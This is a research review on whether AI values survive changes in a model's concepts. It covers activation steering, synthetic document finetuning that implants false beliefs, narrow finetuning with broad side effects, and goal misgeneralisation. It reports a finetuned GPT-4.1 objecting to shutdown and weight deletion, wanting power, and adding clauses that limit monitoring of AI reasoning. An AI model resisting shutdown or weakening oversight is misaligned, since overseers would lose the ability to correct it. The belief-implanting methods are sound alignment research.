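Neither view's proponents predicted this result, so the interpretations here are inferred from their premises. Someone who thinks values are fragile can point out that changing how a model represents itself also changed its answers about religion, love and hope. A supporter of natural abstractions can reply that these beliefs are linked in people too, since people who see minds in non-human things also tend to hold more spiritual beliefs. On this view, the stable rating for humans might mean that the core of the concept of mind survived, but this is weak evidence because that rating was already close to 7, where all the others ended up.

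The co-adaptation view makes no clear prediction about the survey answers, because the models received no further training in which their values could adapt. On the persona account, steering may have made the models play a character who claims to be conscious and believes in an afterlife. This explanation fits the survey answers better than it fits the ratings of minds, because few people who believe in an afterlife also think that cars have free will.

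Both main camps can explain the result because beliefs and values changed together and no test checked whether any value had lost its object. Suppose a model values preventing suffering, and steering makes it say that televisions have emotions. If the value still applies to whatever can suffer, the steered model should hesitate before smashing a television, and so should the unsteered model when asked to suppose that televisions have emotions. If the steered model calls televisions sentient but smashes them without hesitation, its value has not changed along with its concept of what can suffer.

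Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that could be adapted for this purpose. Language models had to give medicine to either a sick human or a sick chimpanzee, whose mental abilities varied between versions of the question. Repeating the experiment with steered models would show whether their new beliefs about minds affect whom they save.

### Confounds and their controls

An edit can change a model's answers simply by damaging the model. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) cites evidence that changing 1% of a model's parameters can sharply reduce its performance on other tasks. The basic control is to test the model's general abilities at every strength of the edit. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) did this with tests of knowledge, language and ethics while steering models towards different moral considerations. Steering towards relationships barely affected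 accuracy on the ethics test, but strong steering towards consequences or emotions reduced it.

Researchers should also apply a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, because even a random change can push answers in one direction. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, found that random vectors reduced utilitarian reasoning more than Kantian reasoning in all three models they tested. Without this control, a researcher could conclude that a steering vector had made a model more Kantian when a random vector could have had the same effect. Kim and colleagues report no random-vector control for their steering experiments.

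Xu and Sun tested whether a steering vector carries several concepts at once, which comparison with a random vector can't reveal. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges acts by rules, and another for utilitarianism, which judges them by the welfare they produce. Each came from the difference between an instruction to use that framework and a neutral instruction. Both vectors changed the Kantian and utilitarian scores in almost the same way, and they often produced identical answers. Only 5–8% of each vector's squared length distinguished the frameworks. Most of the rest seems to be a general request to apply some ethical framework. Prompts separated the two frameworks, and vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones behaved differently, so the method can detect a specific effect when there is one.

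The control is therefore a vector built in the same way for a competing concept. Kim and colleagues used exchanges that differ in whether the AI says yes or no as well as in what it says about consciousness. A suitable control would use exchanges in which an AI affirms or denies something else about itself, such as having a body. If that vector also made the models express belief in vampires, the effect would have little to do with consciousness.

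An edit may be too local to count as an ontology shift, so before measuring any value, researchers should check that the model uses the new concept in reworded, negated and indirect questions, and that it has reclassified the relevant examples. They should set the required scores for these checks in advance.

Edits that spread further can also do more damage, so researchers need controls for both. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit changed more of the facts it should have changed than ROME did (66.8% compared with 60.5%), but it also disturbed more of the facts it should have left alone (71.2% compared with 65.9%). GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, did better than either on both measures (68.2% and 54.5%), so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

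## Experiments that retrain a model on new beliefs

Retraining can affect a model more broadly than a weight edit, because thousands of training examples can apply a new belief in many settings. Most of the experiments in this section do not produce an ontology shift, because they teach a model something it can already express in its old concepts. But they show whether a model really adopts what researchers teach it, and how far the teaching changes preferences that are absent from the training data.

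### Does the new belief take hold?

Synthetic document finetuning starts with an account of an imaginary world in which a chosen claim is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used accounts several paragraphs long, with background, supporting reasoning and likely consequences. A language model turned each account into academic papers, news articles, textbook pages and other documents. In one case, the documents treated 450°F, not 350°F, as the normal temperature for baking a cake. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They included the web pages partly because a model trained on the documents alone tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

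A model can repeat a claim without believing it, so the researchers measured *belief depth* in three ways. Generality is whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it, for example when it writes code for a smart oven or estimates what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Robustness is whether the belief survives a challenge, such as a warning that the model's latest training was false, or a debate with a second model that points out contradictions. Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements.

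The results depended on how plausible the claim was. Beliefs about invented recent events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, passed nearly every test. Beliefs in subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air, also mostly survived when the models were challenged. Beliefs that contradict basic science did worst. One model was taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It applied the false law to physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it.

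The strictest test searched a smaller model's activations for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. It missed every invented event dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated earlier, but it caught most of the other claims. The model may have believed even the claims the test caught, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

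Other methods did worse. Edits made with AlphaEdit seldom generalised, which fits the results on ripple effects. Prompts changed the model's answers only until someone challenged them, whereas even longer reasoning did little to dislodge beliefs learned from synthetic documents.

These results suggest which ontology shifts researchers can induce. The diamond collector's lesson, that sparkling hard stones come in two kinds, contradicts little that a model has already learned, so training on documents should implant it easily. A belief that diamonds contain no carbon would probably stay brittle. However, Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, so their results don't show whether the method works for large, connected systems of belief or for normative beliefs. A change of ontology is more like a connected system, because many statements have to change together.

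### Beliefs that a prompt can switch on

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim in a marked part of its prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many claims, with each document's claim in the prompt before it. They then gave the model claims it had never seen and measured how often it acted on them without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

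For comparison, they finetuned 25 models on one claim each. The prompt-driven model reasoned from most claims nearly as often as these models did, but it cited the prompt more often in practical tasks and gave up its belief more often when a user pushed back. The separately finetuned models became worse at telling real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts, while the prompt-driven model kept most of this ability. Every model scored about as well as the original on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so those tests did not detect the damage.

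A model that confuses fiction with reality might act on different values, so retraining experiments should test for this confusion as well as for general ability. A useful control would be a model that is given the new belief in its prompt. Researchers could compare its choices with and without the belief while its weights stay the same, although the belief would be weaker than one learned through retraining.

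### Why a shallow belief hides the answer

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that researchers can't assume a model holds a belief they have tried to implant. The paper describes an agent by what it believes, what it wants and what it does, and any two of these help to predict the third. Researchers studying a model's values observe what it does and try to infer what it wants, so they need to know what it believes.

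If retraining often fails to change a model's concepts, finding that its values survived is very weak evidence for the robust-values view. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that when a model truly adopts new concepts, its values survive 30% of the time on the fragile-values view and 90% of the time on the robust-values view. Survival is then three times as probable on the robust-values view. But if only one model in five adopts the new concepts and the other four keep their old concepts and values, the probability of survival is 86% on the fragile-values view and 98% on the robust-values view, a ratio of about 1.1.

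Failures are easier to interpret. New concepts that a model ignored can't have caused its values to fail, although damage from the training might have.

Researchers also need to check the belief in the same kind of task they use to test the value. The model that used the false law of gravity in its calculations, for example, rejected that law when criticising a text. Smith and colleagues found that beliefs from prompts also vary in how firmly the model holds them. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, they could hardly persuade it otherwise. When they gave it less plausible roles, it almost always dropped them when told to stop role-playing.

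### Training a model to claim that it is conscious

In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) changed how models describe themselves by finetuning them on 600 short examples in which an AI says it is conscious and has feelings. The models normally deny being conscious. The researchers then tested 20 preferences that the examples never mention, such as whether the model minds being shut down. As with the steering experiments, the results don't depend on whether any model is conscious.

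OpenAI's GPT-4.1 changed the most. It sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, and it said that AI systems deserve moral consideration. In one test, a simulated user invited it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of AI systems, and it sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring. It didn't hide these additions, and it kept helping with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, changed in the same directions but less.

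A control model trained to claim that it was running on a toaster didn't differ significantly from the original model, so learning to make strange claims about itself isn't enough to produce the effect. One commenter suspected that the effect spread only because GPT-4.1 would never have written the training answers itself. A member of the team repeated the training with answers the model had written, and the effect was stronger, possibly because those answers were longer and said more about consciousness.

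Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) list how often the finetuned GPT-4.1 expressed each preference in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They also tested the model without finetuning, either with ten of the training examples in its prompt or after telling it to pretend to be conscious. The table shows half of the preferences. Its last column shows ratings from −5 to +5, which a commenter got by asking GPT-4.1 without finetuning how good or bad each thing would be for a conscious AI.

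| Preference | Finetuned | Ten examples in prompt | Told to pretend | Untrained model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours recursive self-improvement | 94% | 50% | 73% | +1 |
| Deserves moral consideration | 63% | 90% | 100% | +5 |
| Objects to changes in its persona | 54% | 28% | 97% | −5 |
| Wants more power | 51% | 87% | 100% | +2 |
| Objects to deletion of its weights | 33% | 14% | 100% | −4 |
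| Objects to being used as a tool | 29% | 24% | 93% | −5 |
| Objects to being shut down | 25% | 12% | 97% | −4 |
| Resents humans | 22% | 18% | 100% | −2 |
| Wants more autonomy | 9% | 9% | 80% | +4 |
| Objects to monitoring of its written reasoning | 2% | 8% | 70% | −2 |
| Average of all 20 | 31.5% | 27.4% | 82.3% | – |

These rates don't show how much the training changed the model's preferences, because the list has no figures for the untrained model without a special prompt. GPT-4.1 may have favoured self-improvement nearly as often before the training. The individual rates also need caution, because the last two are low, yet Chua and colleagues name autonomy and the privacy of thoughts among the strongest shifts.

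Telling the model to pretend to be a conscious AI moved its preferences in the same directions as finetuning, but much further. Putting ten examples in the prompt matched the finetuned model more closely, with an average difference of 14 points per preference, compared with 53 for pretending. The finetuned model therefore behaves more like a model that has drawn conclusions from a few examples than like one told to pretend.

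### Old values or new ones?

The commenter who collected the ratings believes that GPT-4.1's values never changed. On this account, the model already treated deceiving or deleting a conscious AI as wrong, and the training made it believe that it was conscious. As evidence, the commenter reported a correlation of 0.77 between the ratings and the experiment's results.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Pairing the 20 ratings with the 20 published rates, with a minus sign for each objection, also gives 0.77, but the result would have been 0.78 if all 20 rates had been identical. The correlation comes almost entirely from how the researchers worded the preferences. For example, they counted how often the model objects to shutdown, not how often it welcomes shutdown, and in 17 of the 20 cases the untrained model's rating has the same direction as the wording. Counting only the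 strength of each rating lowers the correlation to 0.29. Leaving out the two preferences with rates of 94%, which may have been common before the training, raises it to 0.44. With so few preferences, either figure could be due to chance. The old values match the directions the researchers chose to count, but they hardly predict which preferences would be common.

The other reading is that the training produced values nobody chose. Resentment of humans fits this reading best. Before finetuning, the model answered that it would be bad for a conscious AI to hold negative views of humans, but after finetuning it expressed resentment 22% of the time. A member of the team also asked why the model had become a conscious AI that is kind to people, when pretraining data contain many hostile conscious AIs. The commenter replied that it was still mostly ChatGPT, with ChatGPT's preferences and one new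 belief.

Both main camps can explain the result, though the explanations given here are inferred from their premises. A supporter of robust values can say that the model's concern for conscious beings carried over to a new case, the model itself. A supporter of fragile values can say that the model used to accept shutdown and monitoring, as its developers wanted, and stopped accepting them once it classified itself differently. Which explanation is right depends on what the values were meant to refer to, and nobody specified that in advance.

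The experiment slightly favours the robust-values view, because the model remained helpful and open and most of its new preferences agree with its earlier judgments. It's unclear how deeply the model believed that it was conscious. Sutradhar and Roger point out that a model's behaviour can't show whether it believes a claim about its own situation or is just going along with it. A conditional baseline would help, but its wording matters. GPT-4.1 always resented humans when it pretended to be a conscious AI, but it disapproved of resentment when it judged what would be good for one.

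### Small datasets with broad effects

Training on a narrow subject can change far more than one belief. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it uses obsolete 19th-century names for bird species. Afterwards, the model often acted as if it were the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. It said the United States had 38 states, and it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to use the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia, and it behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s.

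Betley and colleagues' explanation resembles the persona account. A modern assistant would hardly ever answer only with outdated bird names, so the examples make a 19th-century speaker much more probable. But a speaker who is old-fashioned only about birds would fit the examples equally well, and more examples about birds can't distinguish the two. If a model initially assigns the general 19th-century speaker 99 times the probability of the bird specialist, the ratio will still be 99 to 1 after all 208 examples. Betley and colleagues suggest that pretraining favours the general speaker because the texts contain many people from the 19th century but nobody who is old-fashioned only about birds. They acknowledge that explaining the result afterwards is different from predicting it.

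The experiment moderately favours the persona account, because new labels for one group of animals changed answers about unrelated subjects in a coherent way. It is weaker evidence about values, since the number of states and the latest inventions are matters of fact. Still, the result makes it more plausible that the diamond collector could pick up a dealer's character from its gem handbooks.

Graham and colleagues measured political leaning, which is closer to values. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on dry, academic answers to 200 economics questions. The answers leaned right in one dataset, left in another and neither way in a third. A language model then rated the political leaning of the finetuned models' answers on ten other subjects, including criminal justice, health and cultural taste. The right-leaning dataset moved these answers 0.19 points to the right on average, and the left-leaning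 one moved them 0.17 points to the left. Both shifts were nearly three-quarters as large as the shifts on new economics questions. Multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, showed the same pattern.

Graham and colleagues asked the models eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?" The right-leaning model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the untrained and balanced models gave none.

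Graham and colleagues also gave the model five of the training examples in its prompt, without finetuning it. Left-leaning economics examples moved it about 0.15 points on the ten other subjects, close to the effect of finetuning, but right-leaning ones hardly moved it. The model extended right-leaning economics to other subjects only after finetuning. They note that the gap is largest for outputs that safety training would normally suppress.

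The balanced model's results suggest that ideology explains only part of this. Graham and colleagues gave the models 85 prompts about extreme right-wing views, many of which pushed the model to agree, and scored the answers from 0 (not extreme) to 1. The untrained model scored 0.09, while the balanced and right-leaning models both scored 0.28. The right-leaning model's score also rose on a similar set of left-wing prompts, from 0.11 to 0.31. Training on academic prose may therefore have weakened the model's restraint in general.

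The models' views also didn't fit neatly on a left-right scale. The right-leaning economics model engaged with claims about race and intelligence when they sounded academic, but it resisted conspiracy theories. In a poster about the work, Graham and colleagues write that the models seem to adopt specific personas and that the mechanism is still unknown. The study moderately favours the persona account, although a simple loss of restraint could also explain the balanced model's scores.

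The study matters to the dispute about ontology shifts mainly because it shows the need for controls. Training on the economics answers changed the model's views on race and crime, even though the answers introduced no new concepts. So if a model's values shift after researchers teach it a new ontology, the ontology may not be the cause. To check, the researchers would also need to train a second copy on documents with the same tone and outlook but no new concepts. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary assistant examples only partly solves the problem. In the economics study, it halved the leftward shift, and the rightward shift remained significant on two of the ten subjects.

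### From reactions back to beliefs

A member of the Consciousness Cluster team suggested reversing that experiment by training a model to value the privacy of its reasoning and checking whether it then claims to be conscious. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with ordinary human beliefs. The researchers trained ten open models on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each model learned from about 340 reactions, all written as if by someone who held a particular belief about themselves. The six beliefs were that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposites of these. Words that name the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

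The models then took a questionnaire written by clinicians, which covered subjects the training had not, such as how they cope, what they remember and how they explain events. Each question offered six replies, one for each belief. Before training, the models chose the reply for any given belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. After training, they chose the reply for the trained belief 31–41% of the time. Training on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events didn't produce this increase. A general change of mood doesn't fully explain it, because when the models chose a reply with the same positive or negative tone as the trained belief, it matched that belief about half the time, compared with a third by chance.

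The new beliefs also affected behaviour. Models trained to believe they were incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained to believe they were capable, on factual questions that both groups could answer correctly. When the researchers removed that option, the two groups answered the same number of questions correctly. Wu and colleagues predicted this effect before they tested it, and it appeared in all five sets of models. They based the prediction on Aaron Beck's theory of how beliefs about oneself shape people's reactions, not on any of the views about ontology shifts.

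This effect can be read in the same two ways as the claims of consciousness. The model may have become less helpful, since it withholds answers it could give correctly. Or it may value accuracy and hold back because it believes it is incapable, which is a robust-values interpretation. Again, neither camp stated a prediction.

The word "belief" may also be too strong. Wu and colleagues corrected for how much one model, Llama-3.1-8B, favoured each reply after a neutral opening. The shift then fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Training had largely made the model favour certain replies whatever the situation.

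Wu and colleagues also varied how they presented the training reactions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. This gives modest support to the persona account, on which a model learns most about its own character from its own replies. The study also supports a premise of the co-adaptation view, because training one part of a model's outlook changed other parts too. It provides little evidence about whether values survive new concepts, since the models' concepts stayed the same.

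### Redescribing what a model values

None of these experiments continued a model's pretraining on texts that redescribe valued things in lower-level terms, such as people as arrangements of atoms or promises as strategies in repeated games. The theorem on natural latents applies to this case, and the natural-abstraction view makes its clearest prediction here, that the model should treat people as well as it did before. The fragile-values view predicts that the model will discuss the atoms competently but care less about people. Both predictions are derived from the views themselves.

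The tone of the texts could determine the result. A writer who calls people "mere atoms" may also sound cold, and the bird-name experiment suggests that a model would pick up this attitude along with the physics. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare three sets of texts: one that describes people's atoms coldly, one that describes them affectionately, and one that describes clouds or rust coldly. If the model's concern for people fell after both cold sets but not after the affectionate one, the likely cause would be a change in the model's character.

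It would also be hard to tell whether the model had adopted the redescription. A language model would correctly answer quiz questions about people consisting of atoms even before the training, so a quiz could not show that the training had worked. Researchers would have to show that the model had started to use the lower-level description when making choices about people, for example by altering the activations that represent that description and checking whether the choices change.

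## Experiments that change the environment or the context

When only a model's environment or context changes, damage from editing or further training can't explain a change in its behaviour. But the new environment may not have changed the model's concepts, so researchers first have to check whether an ontology shift has occurred.

### Model splintering

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for cases where the features behind a goal stop occurring together. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes an AI that learns from pictures of faces. Every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad", so the AI has no reason to distinguish the expression from the text. Once the AI can change the text, it can produce an unsmiling face labelled "happy".

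The formal version starts with a reward R that depends on the features of an old model. A map *q* takes each situation in the new model to the old situation it corresponds to, much as de Blanc's φ takes new states to old ones. A new reward R* carries R over if it gives the same values wherever the old model applied:

R*(*e*) = R(*q*(*e*))

The reward splinters if several simple choices of R* satisfy this but disagree about new situations. For the faces, let *s* be 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise, and let *t* be 1 for "happy" and 0 for "sad". In training *s* always equals *t*, so any reward of the form α*s* + (1 − α)*t* fits perfectly. An unsmiling face labelled "happy" gets a reward of 1 − α, but the training pictures don't determine α.

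Armstrong puts all changes of this kind on a continuum. At one end are questions with obvious answers, such as whether a repainted car is still a car. At the other end are extreme changes of ontology, where it may be unclear how to carry a concept over. The continuum is a reasonable way to describe how hard the problem is, but it leaves out whether the agent itself changes. For example, a classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs may call a white cat a dog. Colour no longer predicts species in its environment, but the classifier still has the same concepts. Its ontology shifts only if it starts to represent colour and species separately.

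Armstrong's prediction belongs to neither camp. If an AI's world model improves while its goals keep their original definitions, Armstrong expects the result to go badly wrong, but thinks goals that change along with the model would solve part of the alignment problem. Armstrong adds that no theory shows that changing goals in this way must succeed or must fail, and considers this mostly a question for experiments.

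### Goal misgeneralisation

The classic experiments used small game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was the only source of reward and always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

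A success rate alone can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent probably got most of the coins because they were in its way. A referent-tracking score of 59% would therefore be very weak evidence of what the agent valued.

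Langosco and colleagues also rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the trainers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things.

Another of their tests is relevant to the mechanism-based view. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, the actor kept running right in all 114 cases. Someone inferring the agent's values from the critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

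Language models can misgeneralise without reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. In each dialogue, the model asked for the values of two unknown letters and then answered. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

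Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce a failure, so the examples can't show how common such failures are. They suggest taking the features that stay fixed in training and measuring what fraction of them cause goal misgeneralisation when they vary later. This measurement would be much more useful for comparing the views than another striking example.

### Telling a lost goal from a lost skill

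An agent that misses the coin might be pursuing a different goal, or it might have lost the ability to jump. Shah and colleagues show the difference with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe its own penalties. It had kept its skills, because it still navigated well. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of skill.

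Their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires that the agent could still do the intended task. They count it as capable if a little tuning or a better prompt makes it perform well quickly compared with learning the task from scratch.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a statistical test that needs only the agent's path. They calculate how probable the path would be for an agent pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals, and how probable it would be for a device that follows a policy without a goal, averaged over possible policies. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

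P(goal-directed | path) = *p*(path | agent) / [*p*(path | agent) + *p*(path | device)]

One method calculates the probability that an agent's path is goal-directed. In a small grid world, that probability was above 0.999 for a path to the goal's old location and 0.067 for the path of an agent that got stuck after its starting point moved. The method correctly separated the two failures, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

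### A value that was ambiguous from the start

The CoinRun agents' weights stayed the same between training and testing, so moving the coin can't have changed their concepts or their values. It revealed a preference for running right that they already had. The test is in effect a conditional baseline, because it measures what an agent whose ontology hasn't shifted does when the coin is no longer at the right end of the level.

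*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows how training can leave such an ambiguity. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. A maze *distinguishes* the cheese from the corner if the best route to the corner can be a bad route to the cheese. Suppose a share α of the training mazes distinguish the two, and the maximum reward in any maze is 1. The average reward of a mouse that always takes the best route to the corner is then at most α below the best possible. If α is no greater than ε, training that accepts any policy within ε of the best can produce this mouse.

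The theorem shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained the mouse against an adversary that picks the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best policy. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks mazes where the cheese is outside the corner. In theory, ideal training of this kind prevents the failure. In their experiments, current versions of the method did better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed.

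*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may pursue the wrong goal elsewhere.

These experiments support Yudkowsky's stated claim that training on an exact objective doesn't make a system keep pursuing it in a new environment. They don't show whether the fragile-values or the robust-values view is right about changes of ontology, because both camps can explain an agent that runs right and a collector that takes both kinds of stone. Wentworth could also dismiss these agents as too narrow to test natural abstractions. The results fit the mechanism-based view best, because the outcome depended on which cue guided the agent's choices. That interpretation is derived, and it would be better supported if researchers had identified the cue before the test.

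*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict an agent's behaviour from its training history. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 new environments. The co-adaptation view needs this kind of evidence because it holds that the order and timing of rewards affect which values survive.

### Language-model agents in grid worlds

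In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square on a grid one step at a time. Reflecting the grid, rotating it or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change the model's performance. None of the rival views implies that rotating a grid should change a value, so this result doesn't separate them.

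In a more informative test, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 3% of the agent's moves took it off the shortest route, and 75% of those were towards the key. It reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time.

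The key seems to have attracted the agent even though the prompt gave it no reason to want one. This is modest evidence that a surface cue can influence choices alongside a stated goal. It isn't evidence about whether values survive a change of ontology, because the agent's concepts stayed the same.

Arghal and colleagues warn that an agent's limited abilities can look like a lack of commitment to its goal. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to separate the possible causes of failure in a similar grid. They used probes to estimate where the agent believed it was, and inferred how much it valued each state from its past moves. Their *belief–action gap* is the value the agent loses by not making the best move for its own estimated beliefs and values:

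gap = max over *b* of E[*v*(*b*)] − E[*v*(*a*)]

Here *a* is the agent's move, *b* ranges over the available moves, and *v* is the inferred value of the state that a move leads to. E averages over all the states the agent might believe it is in. If the best available move is worth 2 and the agent makes one worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The probes' estimates of the agent's state became less certain after reasoning, so better information about that state doesn't explain the improvement. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but went that way anyway.

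The estimated values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Some of the gap may therefore come from poor estimates of what the agent wanted. The study doesn't distinguish between the rival views about ontology shifts, but it shows another way to misread a failure after one. The agent could understand the new concepts and keep its value, yet fail to act on either.

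### Worlds with different rules

Changing the laws of a simulated world comes closer to de Blanc's case, because an agent may need new concepts to predict what happens. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a test in which language models explore 14 scenes, each with one changed physical law, and a control scene with normal physics. In one scene, two balls rise whenever they are close together. The models can build their own apparatus, and other language models evaluate their reports.

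*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) introduces Interphyre, a two-dimensional simulator that can run the same agent in the same scene under normal and altered physics. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) uses Mars, an open-world game whose rules contradict common sense. For example, building a table may take two diamonds.

These environments test an agent's competence at discovering laws, transferring strategies or completing tasks. No study of language-model agents under altered physics appears to have measured their goals separately from their competence, so this work doesn't yet distinguish between any of the rival views.

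Researchers could add villagers to Mars to measure whether an agent extends its values to fit new rules. They would first reward the agent for keeping the villagers healthy in a world where meat is nourishing, then move it to one where meat is poisonous and plants are nourishing. If the agent starts eating plants but still gives the villagers meat, it has learned the new rule but hasn't applied it to the villagers' health. If it also keeps eating meat, it probably hasn't learned the rule.

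*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a prediction that such a test could check. It considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. Improving the world model should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the model of what is rewarding is biased, the agent may pursue the wrong goal more effectively. On this account, an agent that learns altered physics quickly could do more harm than one that never learns it.

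### Changing only the context

A language model's environment can be just the text in its context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their opinions before and after they debated another model or read long political texts. They measured actions separately, using tasks in which the choice of a tool implies an opinion. For instance, a task could test whether a model that says it supports veganism chooses a vegan restaurant. The table shows how often the models' answers and actions changed.

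| Model | Answers after debate | Actions after debate | Answers after reading | Actions after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable, because the debates concerned safety and moral dilemmas while the reading concerned politics. Within each half, answers are an unreliable guide to actions. After debates, GPT-5 changed its answers more often than its actions, and Claude did the reverse. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 and Claude over ten rounds, their answers changed early, but their actions changed much more as the conversation grew longer. Even where the totals are similar, a model may not have changed its answer and its action on the same topic.

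Geng and colleagues didn't measure the models' internal beliefs, and a debate about a moral dilemma needs no new concepts. The arguments targeted the models' opinions directly, so the study doesn't distinguish between the fragile-values and robust-values views. It does show that a conversation can change a model's choices without changing its ontology. An experiment that teaches a model new concepts through its context therefore needs a control conversation of the same length that introduces no new concepts.

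Experiments that change an agent's instructions have the same limit. *Technical Report* (2025) describes agents that manage an investment portfolio and receive competing goals, such as low emissions and high profits. When goal switching was the only pressure and an agent's final stated goal had drifted, that goal was nearly always a mixture of the two. Only GPT-4o mini ever stated the competing goal outright. "Emissions" and "profits" meant the same things throughout, so this is drift between goals rather than a value failing to refer to anything.

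### Role-play and represented truth

A prompt can make a model speak from within an older ontology. A model playing Darwin may say that the luminiferous ether transmits light, as physicists of his time believed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such role-play changes what the model represents as true. They had models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, play ten historical figures and five general types of person from past eras.

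The researchers trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. In every test, a system prompt made the model adopt the character's identity. The researchers then compared false claims that the character would have believed with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The probes scored the character's beliefs as somewhat less false, but the scores for the two kinds of claim were close. The model output the claim that the ether exists but still largely represented it as false.

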